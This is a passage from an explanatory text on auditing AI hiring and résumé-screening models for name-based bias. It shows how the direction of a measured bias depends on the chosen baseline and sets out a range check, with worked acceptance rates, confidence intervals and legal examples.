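| Why did the model refuse this applicant? | A realistic applicant whom the model would just accept | The attributions add up to the applicant's shortfall | Any feature that the two applicants share may get no blame |
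| Which part of the network carries the effect? | That part's activity on the counterfactual input | The replacement removes only what differs between the two inputs | The result may hold only for the pairs tested |

The answers can point in different directions without contradicting each other, as the scores for Black names do in the running example.

Explanations of refusals need particular care because applicants may take them as advice. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions are not causal effects unless further assumptions hold. An attribution of -5 points to low income describes a difference from the baseline applicant's score, but does not predict the effect of finding a better-paid job, which could also change the applicant's address, working hours and time with their current employer.

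### Checking whether the direction depends on the baseline

Some questions allow several baselines. "Is this model biased against Hispanic applicants?" does not specify a comparison, and an auditor could reasonably use any other group or applications with no name. The auditor can then check whether the choice matters:

1. Before collecting data, list every baseline that could reasonably answer the question, with a reason for each.
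2. Calculate the group's score under each baseline, with its margin of error.
3. Call the direction settled only if the group's result lies above or below the whole range of baseline results, by more than chance would explain.

A score changes sign between two baselines when the group's result, $r_g$, lies between their results. If $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest baseline results, the model penalises the group under every baseline when $r_g < r_{\min}$ and favours it under every baseline when $r_g > r_{\max}$.

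Suppose the employer's model is also tested with Hispanic names, using the four existing rates as baselines. The table shows the scores if the acceptance rate for Hispanic names is 45% or 54%.

| Baseline | Baseline result | Score at 45% | Score at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 50% | -5 | +4 |
| Black names | 53% | -8 | +1 |
| Asian names | 56% | -11 | -2 |
| No name | 58% | -13 | -4 |

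At 45%, the model penalises Hispanic names whichever baseline the auditor uses. At 54%, it favours them relative to White and Black names but penalises them relative to Asian names and no name, so the direction of the bias depends on the baseline.

The margin of error matters most for the nearest baseline. With 1,000 separate applications in each condition, the 95% interval for the score of -5 runs from -9.4 to -0.6, so the direction is clear. With 500, it runs from -11.2 to +1.2, which includes zero, so the auditor would need more data. Because all four comparisons must point the same way, the auditor does not need the usual correction for running several tests.

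At 54%, the direction would still depend on the baseline even with more data. With 4,000 applications in each condition, the score would be between +1.8 and +6.2 relative to White names and between -6.2 and -1.8 relative to no name, so both effects would be real. With only 1,000, all four intervals include zero, so the auditor could not tell whether the direction depends on the baseline or whether there is any difference at all.

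An average of the listed baselines always lies within their range, so adding it to the list cannot change the verdict. Converting the rates to log-odds cannot change the verdict either, because it preserves their order.

Webster's résumé test allows each group to be compared with two baselines, the other group and a version of the résumé with no name. On the human-resources résumé, Gemini 2.5 scored White men below both baselines, so it penalised them whichever one is used. It scored Black men above White men but below the no-name version, so it favoured them under the first baseline and penalised them under the second.

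The check is open to abuse if anyone can add baselines freely. A company trying to avoid a finding of bias could add a baseline made of applications with a serious defect, such as a missing work history. If the model accepted only 40% of those applications, the group at 45% would no longer fall outside the range. Each baseline therefore needs a reason, and the auditor should measure them all on the same applications.

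### When one question is clearly the relevant one

A critic could object that the check is too strict because, when the other groups serve as baselines, only the highest and lowest groups can show the same direction of bias against every baseline. In Huijzer and Chen's results for GPT-4o, those were people with Moroccan and European-American backgrounds, and the four groups between them would fail the check.

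The check would also not help a rejected Black applicant who wants to know whether a White name would have led to an interview, because the model's treatment of Asian or nameless applicants is irrelevant to that question. Johfre and Freese likewise recommend a single reference category when theory clearly provides one. In one of their examples, a study of whether opioids in a household lead to further prescriptions naturally compares those households with opioid-free ones.

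The objection is correct, but the check already allows for it. If only one baseline suits the question, the range is a single number and the check is an ordinary test against that baseline. The auditor can then report that the model favours White names over Black names, but would need the wider comparison to report that it is biased against Black applicants in general.

A baseline can also seem obvious when it isn't. Johfre and Freese point out that the gender pay gap can combine advantages for men with disadvantages for women, even though men may look like the natural reference group for studying it. Even people who agree on all the facts may disagree about which comparison is relevant.

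Weinberger describes a legal dispute of this kind, in which an employer dismisses a man for being married to a man. If the baseline is a woman married to a man, who would have kept her job, the employee's sex made the difference. If the baseline is a woman married to a woman, who would also have been dismissed, his sexual orientation made the difference and his sex did not. To choose between these baselines, a court has to decide whether the ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation, and more data about the employer would not help it do so.
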